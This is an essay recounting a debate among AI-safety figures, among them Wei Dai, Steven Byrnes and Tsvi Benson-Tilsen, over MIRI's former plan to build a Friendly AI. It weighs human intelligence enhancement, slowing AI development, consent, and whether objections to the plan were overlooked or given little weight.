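When Byrnes asked what Dai would have preferred, Dai quoted his 2011 proposal to produce more geniuses and try to delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes didn't think this would help. Today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance the unfriendly kind. The simplest expectation is that more geniuses would speed up progress on both kinds and lead to the same outcome sooner.

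He considered several ways enhancement might still favour safety. Very able people might be more likely to see the danger, but among the people he knew of, intelligence and good judgement about AI seemed largely unrelated. Better decisions by leaders might help, but a few thousand geniuses wouldn't replace the people who run companies and countries. Byrnes was at first more sympathetic to the idea that parents might one day select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but later added that parents would have no particular reason to choose careful truth-seekers over future founders of AI companies.

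Byrnes's objection is convincing against enhancement by itself. But Dai had also proposed delaying AI, and slowing only AI development would give new researchers more time to work on safety. Byrnes favoured some delay, so he and Dai disagreed mainly about how much time anyone could gain and who would use it well. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka thought enhancement now looked a much better bet than trying to build a Friendly AI directly.

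### Trying without building

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, defended the attempt itself. He thought a team could try to solve alignment without being overconfident, use any solution it found to end the immediate danger, and otherwise build nothing. He believed nobody should build general AI, but that if someone was going to anyway, a team with a real solution, thorough checks, and a sane and moral process for governing the result might be right to go first.

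MIRI's later history partly supports this. In 2011 Shulman predicted that a Friendly AI team would adopt very high standards of proof, and said that a main reason for forming a small team was to have one that could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought Shulman had largely been proved right, because MIRI realised that its confidential research wasn't going to work and changed course.

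But MIRI gave up on a project that was visibly failing. A team would find it harder to stop if its design appeared to work and a competitor was close behind, and MIRI never faced that situation. Dai considered this lucky, because he thought MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked instead of falling far short.

Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down the sane and moral process that Benson-Tilsen had in mind. He also distrusted checks by a small team that was trying to work fast and in secret, and repeated his old comparison with the flaws that cryptographers find in published security proofs. He would have been more comfortable with scrutiny by thousands of world-class researchers over years or decades, through institutions designed to limit bias, but that was impossible for a project that had to be fast and secret.

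Benson-Tilsen thought this argument proved too much. Although many people are wrongly confident in their own encryption, experts do build systems that they know are probably quite secure, and they can say which attacks and mathematical assumptions the guarantee covers. That is true, but experts learned this by watching many earlier systems fail, and nobody could learn this way from sovereign AIs.

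By the end, Benson-Tilsen thought the two of them agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident, and that nobody knew how to meet the very high standard that building general AI should require. He expected them to disagree about how overconfident Yudkowsky had been and how far a team could lower that standard in a desperate situation.

### Unknown, or known and given little weight?

If the objections to the plan were unknown in 2013, a longer search might have kept MIRI from pursuing it. If people knew about them but gave them little weight, more searching would probably have turned up more objections that nobody acted on.

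The record mostly supports the second explanation. Dai's 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* argued from past attempts at philosophy that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the questions it needed to settle. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that even a design approved by a hundred experts would probably fail, and Dai had mentioned in 2011 that an attempt to build Friendly AI might provoke competitors. In the 2025 post, Dai identified only the concept of illegible problems as new. He thought the general idea of hidden traps had already come up or should have been obvious.

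The evidence is weaker for power and consent. Yudkowsky had thought about whose values the machine should carry out, but who has the right to switch it on is a separate question. Dai's post doesn't cite anyone raising consent with MIRI earlier. Still, people don't need a new theory to see that others may object when a small group risks their lives without asking them, so it would be odd to call this consideration undiscovered.

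Enhancement wasn't a new idea either. Vernor Vinge had discussed it in 1993 as one route to the Singularity, and Yudkowsky had published his reasons for working on AI instead. In 2011 Justin Shovelain circulated a document that argued for enhancing intelligence first, and he told Dai that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai didn't know why nothing came of it. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI was part of the reason, but said he had no direct evidence. Benson-Tilsen offered another possible reason, which was that people assumed someone else was already doing the work. In recent years, when he said that enhancement needed people and money, some had replied that surely MIRI was working on it.

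Giving an objection little weight can be reasonable. If Byrnes is right that every project would have had the same faults, MIRI had reason not to base its choice on them. Yudkowsky had also admitted in 2006 that he wasn't sure of his choice. But he didn't reply to many of Dai's posts, so the public record shows which objections were available but seldom how he weighed them. Dai also selected most of that record, and he is defending his own arguments.

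Dai drew the broader lesson that humans are much worse at strategic thinking than at inventing technology. After reading Vinge at college, he had expected whole academic disciplines to study which route to the Singularity humanity should take. He wondered why people whose job was to think about such questions hadn't tried to talk MIRI out of its plan. He saw no obvious way to improve human strategic thinking, and thought that making AI systems better at strategy could be dangerous as well as useful. He therefore returned to his conclusion from twelve years earlier, that people should try to pause or slow AI development to gain time to work this out.
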